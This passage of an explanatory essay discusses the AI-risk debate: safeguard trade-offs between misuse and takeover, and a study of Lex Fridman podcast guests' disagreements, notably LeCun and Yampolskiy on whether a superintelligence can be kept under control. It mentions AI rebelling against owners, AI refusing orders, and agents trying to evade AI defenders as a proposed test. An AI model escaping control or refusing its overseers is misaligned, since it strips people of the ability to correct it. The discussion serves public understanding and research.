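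Some safeguards, such as better computer security, reduce the risks of both misuse and takeover. Others reduce one risk but increase the other. An AI that always obeys its owner is less likely to rebel, but it would also obey a dictator who owned it. People who mainly fear misuse may therefore want AI that refuses some orders, while people who mainly fear takeover may worry that it would start refusing others too.

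### Which steps divide the two camps

Much of the public argument sounds like a clash of values between people who love technology and people who fear it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this in *Why They Disagree* with transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

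They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI can be kept under control. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Like Buterin, he thinks people's own AI assistants could protect them from manipulation, and he expects new discoveries to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to writing the most complicated program in history without a bug, then keeping it bug-free for a century while it rewrites itself. He also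 thinks nobody would get a second chance if control failed.

These two mostly disagree about steps 4 and 5, namely whether people, with help from other AI, could stop a dangerous system, and whether they could recover if they failed.

Other guests disagreed about earlier steps. The optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which contradicts step 1. Some also argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals, which contradicts step 3. The pessimists most often described a superintelligence whose goals had no place for people.

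Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whose premises were true. Some of the recordings are eight years old, and doubts about step 1 were much easier to defend then. If those doubts continue to weaken, more of the debate will probably focus on the question that divides LeCun and Yampolskiy. Researchers can partly test that question now by letting groups of agents try to evade defenders with equally good AI and measuring how often the defenders notice in time.
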